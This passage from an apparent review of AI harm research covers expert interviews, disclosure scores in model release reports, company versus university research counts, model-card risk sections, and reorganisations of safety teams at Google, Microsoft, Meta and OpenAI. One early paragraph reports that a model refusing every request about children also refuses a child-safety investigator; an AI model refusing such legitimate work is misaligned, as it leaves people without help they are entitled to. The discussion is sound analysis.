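- **Child safety.** Platforms find known abuse images by computing a digital fingerprint of each upload and comparing it with a list. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on the list, so participants expected the system to need fundamental changes.
- **Scams.** Defenders already used AI against organised criminals. Participants expected both sides to improve and the uneasy balance to continue.
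- **Elections.** Misinformation was already overwhelming the defenders, and participants thought older problems such as propaganda still mattered more than generated content.

The experts on hate and harassment also worried about staffing. AI can remove obvious abuse cheaply, leaving human moderators to handle coded insults that require knowledge of the context. One participant feared that executives, seeing AI handle the worst material and considering only the cost, would dismiss the moderators who understood the rest.

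Kelley and colleagues propose that models be tested with help from trust-and-safety experts, who know the coded language and changing tactics that a general safety test misses. They also report that a model that refuses every request concerning children will block some abusers but will also refuse to help a child-safety investigator. The investigator may then turn to an open model with fewer safeguards, as attackers already do. One remedy would be to give vetted experts access to a version with fewer restrictions.

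Participants' optimism about defence should be treated with some caution because one exercise asked them to write a hopeful story, set two years ahead, in which generative AI reduced harm in their field. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that the workshop's design may have influenced what people said, although open discussion and the participants' existing opinions probably limited the effect.

The complaints about priorities are harder to attribute to the exercise. One participant who worked on child safety said reports sometimes rose by a couple of hundred percent in a year while resources stayed flat. Others objected that too much money and attention went to what AI might do in ten years and too little to abuse that was already happening. These experts saw their work as competing for resources mainly with work on future AI, not with the older work on fairness. They could describe the shortages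 in their own field, but most could not see how an AI developer divided its budget.

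## Counts of release reports and research papers: which harms get attention

Published documents allow a broader comparison than interviews, because researchers can count how often developers address each harm and track changes over time. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* for 186 reports that developers published with new foundation models between 2018 and 2025. They also examined 248 sources that appeared after a model's release. Outsiders wrote 211 of these, developers wrote 17, and in the other 20 developers tested rivals' models alongside their own.

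The study covers seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech and violence, performance gaps between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Bias and performance gaps belong to the older fairness work, while sensitive content is closer to the newer worry about what a company's own chatbot says.

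### How the scores work

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored each document from 0 to 3 on each topic. Applied to bias, the scoring guide gives results like these:

| Score | What the document contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific | A promise to develop AI responsibly |
| 1 | A vague mention | "We check our model for bias" |
| 2 | A concrete result with little explanation | The model's percentage score on a named bias test |
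| 3 | Enough detail to understand or repeat the test | The same score, with the data, the measure, the design of the experiment and its limits |

The guide's scale for costs is slightly different. A report scores 1 on environmental cost if it gives details, such as chip type and running time, that would let a reader estimate the carbon emissions. It scores 2 if it gives a carbon figure without explanation, and 3 if it also shows how the figure was derived.

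The scores measure disclosure, so a model that does badly on a bias test can earn a 3 if its developer describes the test well. Any model scores 0 if its developer publishes nothing. The scoring was fairly consistent. Two people who independently scored a sample of 390 items agreed exactly on 85% of them and came within one point on 96%.

### The gap between developers and outsiders

Developers' evaluations of their own models averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The size of this gap depends partly on how the averages count topics with no published results. A developer received 0 for any topic on which it published nothing, whereas the third-party average appears to cover only the topics that third parties studied. The developers' average also seems to include results they published after the release reports, since the 186 release reports alone average 0.56.

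The study's tables show both how often developers omit a topic and how much detail they give when they cover it. Each of the 186 reports has seven scores, and 873 of the 1,302 scores are zero. The remaining third average about 1.7. Reports that mention bias average about 2.1 on that topic, which means that they usually give a concrete result. Developers provide less detail than outsiders even on the topics they address, but most of the difference comes from the topics they leave out.

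The choice of sources widens the gap further. Reuel and colleagues accepted blog posts and press releases from developers, but only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards from outside researchers. A paper that said only "we check for bias" would be unlikely to pass peer review.

| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
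| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Performance gaps between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

The third-party column counts each tested model separately, so one paper can contribute many evaluations. Sensitive content accounts for about half of the total. Some of its lead comes from the broad search terms for this topic, which included "culture" and "harm" as well as "toxic". But developers also reported on sensitive content more often than on anything else, and the search terms did not affect which release reports were sampled.

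Only 15 of the 186 reports, or 8.06%, mentioned the people who label training data or review disturbing material. Outsiders can test a public model for stereotypes, but without the developer's disclosure they cannot find out how many people it hired to read violent text, in which countries, or at what pay.

### Reporting by year

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting has declined over time, especially on bias and environmental cost. The quarterly averages are very uneven. The bias score was 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022, 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the quarter after that. These figures come from 4, 22 and 11 models. With only four reports, a single one that scores 3 instead of 0 raises the average by 0.75. Combining the quarters into years gives steadier figures:

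| Year | Reports | Bias | Sensitive content | Performance gaps | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 2025 (three quarters) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Between 2022 and 2025 the bias score fell by about two fifths, and the scores for sensitive content and performance gaps each fell by more than a quarter. Developers disclosed less about all three harms, especially bias, so they had not simply moved their attention from bias to offensive content. Environmental reporting nearly disappeared, with the largest drop between 2022 and 2023.

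Some of the decline reflects a change in which companies were publishing. Google's 15 models in the sample average 2.0 on bias, Mistral's 11 average 0.27, and Alibaba's 10 all score 0. xAI's three models score 0 on every topic. As more companies that report little release models, the overall average falls even if no company changes how much it reports.

Reuel and colleagues therefore also compared successive models from the same company. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. These comparisons are better evidence of a real change than the yearly averages, though each covers only a few models.

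The study covers general models and excludes those that a company has adapted for a particular use, so it contains no evidence about lending or hiring systems. It also excludes joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, because they concern dangers such as biological weapons. The fall in bias reporting may have coincided with a rise in that kind of testing, but the scores cannot show whether one caused the other.

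### Reasons given in interviews

The researchers also interviewed ten people who develop or run such evaluations: five at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil-society organisation. A company employee who works on model design said that bias receives reasonable consideration but is "not a priority right now", and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". This could mean that the company tests less for bias, or that it still tests but says less about it.

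Sensitive content had stronger backing. The same employee called it "heavily prioritized", especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. A university researcher said that businesses fear for their reputations and already treat toxic output as a corporate risk, but not bias or performance gaps. Someone at a start-up added that sensitive content is easier to measure once the evaluators have settled on a cultural background. Similarly, ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues in 2023 that it was easier to win support for work on toxicity than for work on fairness to a small group.

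One company employee said environmental impact had become a "touchy" subject and that firms preferred to report nothing rather than look bad. Reporting is also difficult because the impact depends on where a data centre is, and some providers of computing power will not reveal the location. But developers reported environmental impact fairly often in 2022, so difficulty alone cannot explain the later silence. The employee who described bias as a low priority said companies tend to run only those evaluations that help sell a product, affect business measures or satisfy a regulator.

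These explanations deserve some caution. The researchers found the interviewees through their own professional contacts and showed them charts of the decline before asking them to explain it. Only five company employees were interviewed, so the interviews can suggest motives but cannot establish how common they are.

### Research papers from companies and universities

Release reports have to describe a particular product, whereas research papers show what a company's scientists study more generally. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and by six American universities for comparison.

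The paper describes its sample as 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439 on generative AI. Its own table lists only 8,261 papers under "All Generative AI". The figures agree if that row leaves out the safety papers:

| | Universities | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 795 | 383 | 1,178 |
| Row labelled "All Generative AI" | 6,104 | 2,157 | 8,261 |
| Sum of the two rows | 6,899 | 2,540 | 9,439 |

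Safety and reliability make up about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. For most comparisons, Strauss and colleagues adjust the counts for authorship, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI. The adjusted totals, including safety papers, are 1,527 for companies and 3,578 for universities.

A language model sorted the safety papers into eight categories. Company research had become increasingly concentrated in two of them, alignment (making a model behave as its developers and users intend) and testing and evaluation. Most of the work in both concerns models before release. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at universities than at companies, and Strauss and colleagues even say that it now gets attention only from academics.

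That last claim is too strong, because OpenAI's study of how ChatGPT's answers change with the user's name came out in 2024, within the period the paper covers. The paper's charts also omit any category in which an institution had fewer than ten adjusted papers, so a blank space can represent several papers. Each paper could also belong to only one category. If a company publishes a new test for gender bias, the language model may classify it as testing and evaluation, in which case it isn't counted as bias research. This rule could explain some of the apparent move from bias to testing, although it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between companies and universities.

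A separate search used words connected with risks in deployed products, such as "hallucinations", "misinformation", "clinician" and "persuasion". It found 67 adjusted company papers, about 4% of the 1,527, and 217 university papers, about 6%. Accuracy was the most common subject among the company papers, with 24. Medicine and finance had nine each, misinformation eight, and behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion six. None of either group's papers on behavioural risks dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

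The 4% is the share of all generative AI research that deals with these risks, not the share of safety research. Most generative AI research aims to make models more capable or cheaper to run. The search words include "hiring" and "financial" but not "deepfake" or "voice cloning", and Strauss and colleagues built the sample mainly around language models. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether companies study harms from images and audio.

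Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to commercial incentives and to a belief among many safety researchers that unlikely catastrophes deserve the most attention. Both explanations are plausible, but counting papers cannot test them. Citation counts give firmer support to their concern about the companies' influence. The companies produced fewer than half as many papers as the universities but received about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for the universities, so the subjects that companies choose shape what other researchers read and build on.

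### A narrower count of safety research

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined technical work against large-scale misuse and accidents. They found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 (39%) were about methods for training models with human preferences, 19 about explaining models' internal workings, ten about making models reliable on unusual inputs, and nine about testing for dangerous capabilities. The remaining 11 covered subjects such as honesty and a model's tendency to seek power.

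Research on fairness falls outside this definition, so the count cannot show that safety work replaced it. Alignment research attracts companies partly because it can also improve their products. Delaney and colleagues point out that training on human preferences began as a safety technique and also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult its users. A company can justify such research as a way to prevent future accidents, protect its reputation and improve its current product. A study showing that a chatbot serves some groups badly may benefit only the company's reputation, and may damage it if the results are embarrassing.

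The agreement between this study and the larger one is weaker evidence than it seems, because Strauss and colleagues included Delaney's list of papers in their data. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version after an error in their code excluded relevant papers. In a count of only 80 items, a search mistake can change the ranking of subjects. The list ends in July 2024, and the balance of company research may have changed since.

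### Risk sections that nobody filled in

Mitchell and colleagues hoped in 2018 that model cards would record where each model fails. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined how often cards on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face did so. In July 2024 the platform held 461,181 model cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations. About 85% of those sections (54,448) contained no substantive information about risk. In 52,983 cases the developer had left the template's instructions in place without writing an answer.

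That leaves 9,668 cards with risk information, about 2% of the total. In an earlier snapshot from October 2022, Rao and colleagues found risk information in 4,179 of 32,111 cards, or 13%. The fall does not necessarily mean that individual developers became more careless, because the number of cards grew fourteenfold in under two years and many newer models are adaptations whose makers may have reused the original card. Most of these models come from students, hobbyists and small teams, so the figures do not show how OpenAI or Google document their models.

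The sections that developers did complete show which risks come to mind most easily. Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract the risks and sort them into categories. They compared the results with a collection of risks from the research literature and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, most of which came from news reports:

| Category | Model cards | Research literature | Recorded incidents |
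|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | not compared here | 27% |
| Technical failures and limits | 37% | not compared here | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |

In these cards, discrimination and toxicity moved from second place in 2022 to first in 2024, and about a quarter of listed risks concerned unfair discrimination or misrepresentation. Among the new harms, developers most neglected deliberate misuse, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of recorded incidents. One developer of a video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces" but did not say how people might misuse them.

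This blind spot may exist because a developer can test a model for bias before uploading it but cannot easily predict how a fraudster will use it. News coverage also favours dramatic frauds, so the harms in reported incidents would differ somewhat from those in model cards even if every developer thought carefully about misuse.

### Deskilling and addiction

Some harms receive little attention in any of these documents. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) focuses on two of them, addiction to chatbots and deskilling, which is the gradual loss of an ability that a person hands over to AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the 2022 to 2025 release documents of seven developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek) for words connected with these and other risks.

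Discrimination and hate speech were a main concern throughout the period. Cybersecurity and weapons gained more attention in the last two years, while deskilling and addiction received very little. A search of papers from leading AI conferences gave a similar result. In 2025 these conferences published about 18,000 papers, more than 2,000 of them on AI safety. Ten dealt with threats to cognition or mental health, of which two were about addiction and none about deskilling.

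Discrimination remained steadily present in Chalkidis and Søgaard's counts, while Reuel and colleagues found a decline in bias reporting, but the two studies measured different things. A keyword search counts a vague sentence about bias the same as a detailed test, so Meta's newest report in Reuel's sample could still count as addressing bias even though it explained far less than earlier ones. Chalkidis and Søgaard also combine discrimination with hate speech, so their category would show no change if a company stopped testing for stereotypes but continued to filter slurs. Both results are consistent with companies continuing to mention bias in their documents while publishing less evidence about it.

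Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons why some harms attract more work than others. Companies must comply with laws on discrimination and illegal content, and they want products that customers trust and are comfortable using. Work on offensive text progresses quickly because such text is easy to recognise and researchers already have datasets and tests for it. Dependence develops over many conversations and is harder to detect. University researchers also tend to follow the problems that industry has made prominent. Chalkidis and Søgaard present these reasons as their own view and did not test them.

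Chalkidis and Søgaard's survey of companies stops in 2025 and is already partly out of date. By 2026 OpenAI was testing its voice models for emotional reliance, and Microsoft had written rules against emotional entanglement. Their count of conference papers also misses some research on the subject. It leaves out a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which they discuss but which did not appear at the conferences they counted. In that study, heavier ChatGPT use went with greater loneliness and emotional dependence. The gap in coverage looks more real for deskilling, since the evidence they cite comes mainly from education, medicine and studies of office work.

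### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a broader range of company disclosures, from training data to the effects of products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, rates 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator on which a company discloses enough. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

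The 17-point drop in transparency in a year does not necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive, because the index and its sample also changed. Stanford University (2025) cautions that this was the first edition to revise the original indicators. The team also raised the standard for several of them, according to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Four companies, including xAI and Midjourney, appeared for the first time.

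Companies that the index had rated before lost points, which new entrants cannot explain. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. The revised indicators may account for part of these losses. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, a change that does not depend on the scoring. It matches the decline in environmental reporting in the release reports.

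Wan and colleagues found that companies generally publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Such overlap matters as much for bias tests as for mathematics tests, because a model that has seen a bias test during training may give the approved answers and still produce stereotypes elsewhere.

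### Testing without publishing, and publishing without acting

All these counts measure what companies made public. They would be a reasonable measure of what companies cared about if companies published a fixed share of their work, but several of the same studies show that the share varies.

OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without an accompanying report, and fairness results for it appeared about a year and a half later. A count of release reports therefore misses the company's fairness testing of this model. Reuel and colleagues found that results published after release tend to be more thorough but help customers less, since many will already have chosen a model by then.

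Content moderation is an even clearer case. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, yet moderation and filtering make up a large part of the safeguards that developers describe in their own documents. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, so their count would have missed most of these descriptions.

Companies also have reasons to keep results private. Delaney and colleagues note that a safety paper can help competitors, because the same technique may make a model more capable, and can show attackers which defences they need to overcome. Sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite a report that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. A fall in published bias work could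 therefore be part of a general decline in publishing.

Companies may be testing for fairness more regularly but publishing less about it. That would reconcile the counts with the interview studies, in which practitioners described fairness testing as more routine than before. The two kinds of evidence may also concern different companies, since many interviewees worked on predictive systems, while the release reports come from developers of general models.

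Publication does not prove action either. Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the risk sections on Hugging Face were exact duplicates of others, so a completed section may show only that a developer copied a card. The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had found that a detailed evaluation does not oblige a company to change its product.

Shares can also mislead when the total is growing, because research on bias can grow while its share of all papers falls. A falling share shows that this research hasn't kept pace with the field, but new work has displaced it only if the number of papers on bias has also fallen. AI research has grown fast enough for the number and the share to move in opposite directions. The leading conferences that Chalkidis and Søgaard searched published about 600 papers on AI safety in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025.

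The most informative cases are companies that stopped disclosing something they used to disclose. Meta's early reports show that it could test for bias and describe the results, and AI21 Labs had already calculated its emissions, so neither company can claim that the work was impossible. They may have stopped measuring or only stopped publishing, but either way customers and researchers lost information.

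## News and company accounts: safety teams formed, moved and closed

Staffing could help show whether a company that publishes less about bias is also testing less, because testing requires staff. But companies rarely publish headcounts, so outsiders learn about safety teams mostly from memos, leaks and former employees' accounts. The records are most complete for Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

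### Google: two early teams and a disputed paper

Google had at least two groups working on responsible AI before generative products arrived. Jen Gennai founded one, Responsible Innovation, in 2018 to put the company's AI Principles into practice. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, the group's experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice worked with product teams to check that results were fair, private and safe. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the other, a research group called Ethical AI. Both had helped write the 2018 model card proposal.

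In late 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper about the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from internet text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work. Gebru set conditions for staying. In December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest.

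In February 2021, Google put its responsible AI groups under one executive, Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who reported to Dean. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as an attempt to stabilise the groups. Google dismissed Mitchell at about the same time, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* treats both Gebru's and Mitchell's exits as dismissals. Samy Bengio, the research manager the Ethical AI team regarded as an ally, resigned in April.

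Responding to critics, a Google spokesman quoted in BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* said that hundreds of people at the company worked on responsible AI and had produced more than 200 publications in a year. These figures may well be accurate, but they don't address the objection from Gebru's supporters that managers could suppress unwelcome findings, since managers could do that to a group of any size.

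The dispute came two years before ChatGPT, when Google had no generative product to protect, so a rush to release chatbots cannot explain it. But it concerned the kind of model that chatbots run on, and Google's researchers were already studying the newer harms as part of their older work on bias.

### Google: towards the model builders and away again

In April 2023 Google combined its Brain research team with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would speed up the company's progress in AI, and Fortune (2023) described it as an effort to keep up with competitors. DeepMind's leaders had tried and failed to win more autonomy in 2021, according to TIME. The responsible AI teams stayed in Google Research, which James Manyika oversaw.

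In his April 2024 memo *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told employees that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to its central trust-and-safety group, where it was spending more on testing. Pichai did not name those teams, though Responsible Innovation's work fits the description. He argued that the changes would clarify who was accountable for what. He also said Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features and investing more in red teaming.

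The memo came two months after Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. BNN Bloomberg (2024) interpreted the investment in trust and safety as a response to the risks of consumer AI products. On that reading, a public failure of a generative product led to more resources for testing. It also put people who had checked products against broad ethical principles alongside people who enforce rules against abuse, although the two jobs require different knowledge.

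In August 2026 Google reversed part of this arrangement. Pichai and Hassabis announced changes to DeepMind's leadership on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's responsibility unit of about 90 people would move to global affairs, the department that runs Google's lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the wider reorganisation to early September.

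The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, reports that staff told managers they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises concern about the unit's ability to detect threats.

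In 2024 Google moved teams closer to the people building its models. It later said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products. Both aims are reasonable, but a team can seldom be close to everyone, so by Google's 2024 reasoning the later move has a drawback. The 90 people are not necessarily the ones who moved in 2024, because staff join and leave. The unit has also taken on dangers that Ethical AI did not study, such as biological weapons.

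The rules for launches may well outlast the reorganisation. Google (2026) describes expert reviews that its AI launches must pass, along with stricter protections for users under 18. Even with these reviews, how much the reviewers know about the model and how hard they can press an objection depend partly on where they work.

### Microsoft: the office stayed and the design team went

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In a reorganisation in October 2022, Microsoft transferred most of them to other jobs in the company, leaving about seven on the team. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had closed the team during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

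The team was part of Microsoft's AI division. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president there, explained the first cut to staff. In a recording Platformer obtained, he said the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said the work was moving into the product teams. Five months later, he told the remaining members that the team would close.

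Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules and handles its sensitive-use reviews. The office sits in the department for legal and public affairs, outside the product divisions. Former members of the ethics and society team said the office could not replace them, because product teams often did not know how to apply its principles. Microsoft answered that it had spent six years adding people to responsible AI work, both in the office and in product teams.

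Before Microsoft introduced Bing Image Creator, an image generator built on OpenAI's technology, members of the team warned that it could imitate living artists closely enough to threaten their income. They suggested blocking artists' names in prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted none of the team's proposals before it began testing the product with the public, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the concern. The team was already working on harms from generative models when it closed, so its closure was not simply a case of new work replacing old.

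Unusually, Microsoft has also published some headcounts. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. It later put the figure at the end of that year at about 400, more than half of them full time. The full-time staff therefore grew from roughly 120 to at least 200 in the year Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, although anyone who followed only the news would have assumed that the number fell. Microsoft decides who counts, and some of the increase may come from changed job titles.

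The former employees' complaint could still be valid despite these figures, because eighty more people who run tests and check requirements may not include a designer who will ask, early on, whether a product should imitate living artists at all.

### Meta: from responsible AI to generative AI

In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. The team of about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others had advised product groups on possible harm to society. Meta said most members would continue similar work elsewhere in the company, but did not guarantee them jobs. The company was cutting costs at the time, which could explain the decision without generative AI playing a part.

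Meta's Responsible AI team, formed in 2019, worked on problems such as bias in the company's models. In June 2022 Meta moved the team from its central AI organisation to a social impact group. Layoffs then shrank the team, and in November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was breaking it up. Most of the remaining members went to the generative AI product group, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in responsible AI and that the staff would still support this work across the company.

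Of all the reorganisations at these four companies, this one comes closest to showing that new work displaced old, because the same people left a team that served the whole company for a group that builds generative products. But nobody outside Meta knows who took over the checks on systems that rank posts or choose advertisements. Some of those checks had to continue whichever team did them, because Meta had agreed in a court-enforceable 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department to reduce differences by sex and race in who sees housing advertisements.

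Business Insider had reported earlier in 2023 that the old team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other groups before it could put its ideas into practice. Joining the generative AI group may have given its members more influence over chatbots than they had ever had over anything else at Meta, if their new managers listened to them.

### Meta: automating the risk reviews

In May 2025 NPR, the American public radio network, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews, which check whether a new feature might violate users' privacy, harm minors or help spread dangerous content. Until then, human reviewers generally had to approve a change before it reached users. Meta's privacy reviews date back to its 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission.

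Under the new procedure, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. Software usually returns a decision immediately, with a list of the risks it has found and the requirements the team must meet. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. A person reviews the project only if the team asks or the project raises unusual risks.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing those decisions, and keeping human experts for new and complex ones. Internal documents reviewed by NPR, however, showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Staff in Ireland would still oversee decisions for users in the European Union.

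Automating 90% of reviews is less alarming if most changes are trivial. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 changes, of which 50 carry a serious risk. It could automate 900 reviews and send the other 100 changes to people, including all 50 serious ones. But if the questionnaire misses one serious case in five, ten will launch without human review. The result depends on how well the questionnaire identifies serious cases, and the product team, which wants to launch, fills it in.

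Zvika Krieger, who had led Meta's Responsible Innovation team, similarly told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employers do not judge them mainly on privacy. He added that earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Another former executive expected faster launches with less scrutiny to create more harm. Both had left Meta, so they were judging the plan rather than its results.

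In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation. Managers told staff that the work needed fewer people because technical controls had improved. Microsoft also uses software to choose the requirements for its generative products, but its staff still examine sensitive uses separately. The important difference between companies may be which cases staff still review, and Meta has not published figures on that.

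### OpenAI: superalignment, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI formed its superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran alignment research, led it. OpenAI gave them four years and promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. It presented the team as an addition to its existing work on harms from current models, such as bias, disinformation and overreliance.

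Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the ten-month-old team and moved its members to other research groups. The company told Bloomberg that this would integrate their work more deeply into its research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised fifth of its computing power and had repeatedly refused the team's requests.

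This case is more informative than most because it involves computing power, which such research is hard to do without. The promise of 20% was specific enough for outsiders to hold OpenAI to it, and if the reports are right, OpenAI broke it while the team still existed. The team would then already have had little influence when OpenAI closed it. Leike complained about competition from product development, but nothing in these accounts shows that superalignment took resources from work on bias.

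### OpenAI: safety and research in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became Vice President of Research and Safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, cites a memo from chief research officer Mark Chen, reported by Wired. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him. Heidecke's responsibilities had included alignment, the automated rubrics OpenAI uses to reward good answers, and tests for dangerous capabilities.

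According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. The arrangement has an advantage because researchers decide how to train a model, and much of its safety depends on that training. But one executive must now weigh safety concerns against research deadlines, whereas two managers might previously have argued about them in front of someone more senior.

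In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team, formed in 2023, assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Its tests supply much of the evidence for decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and noted that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

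OpenAI then denied disbanding the team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin added the denial to the top of the article and admitted that the publication should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

Both accounts describe specialists divided by subject, but they differ on whether those specialists still form a team. Testing clearly continued, because on 7 August OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It remains unclear who assesses the combined risk across subjects. A model that is good at both breaking into computers and improving AI may be more dangerous than a specialist in either subject would conclude alone, so someone needs the time and standing to raise that concern.

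### Departures make news and hiring does not

News coverage gives a lopsided picture of these changes. A researcher who resigns on principle has a story to tell and often an audience on social media. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February 2026 on researchers who had left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other and warned of risks. News organisations don't report routine hiring, such as a company filling 15 posts in content testing, and the company may not announce it either.

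A researcher's departure from one company is not always a loss to the industry. Leike left OpenAI and joined Anthropic in the same month to do similar research. His departure is evidence about OpenAI, but it did not reduce the number of people working on the problem.

Former employees know things that a press office will not disclose, but they may have grievances and may know little about what happened after they left. Current employees risk their jobs if they disagree with the official account, while spokespeople have a strong incentive to describe a closure as integration. A report's reliability therefore depends partly on whether it rests on a document, a recording or one person's memory. Platformer's recording of Montgomery is better evidence than either side's later description.

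Headcounts would help only if companies counted staff the same way each year. A figure that includes every engineer who completed a responsible AI course cannot be compared with a figure for full-time specialists. Even a reliable total would not show how the work is divided, which matters most here. A company could employ 200 people on responsible AI two years in a row while the number testing lending or hiring tools falls from 60 to 10.

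### Where a safety team can sit

Reorganisations at these companies have mostly moved people between three kinds of place:

| Arrangement | Independence | Access to models | Influence over launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | Its manager does not answer for any product's launch date | Depends on product teams, which may share a model late | Strong if a launch needs its approval, otherwise limited to persuasion |
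| Specialists in product or research teams | Weak, because their manager usually wants to launch | The best, and from an early stage | Good for early changes, poor for stopping a launch |
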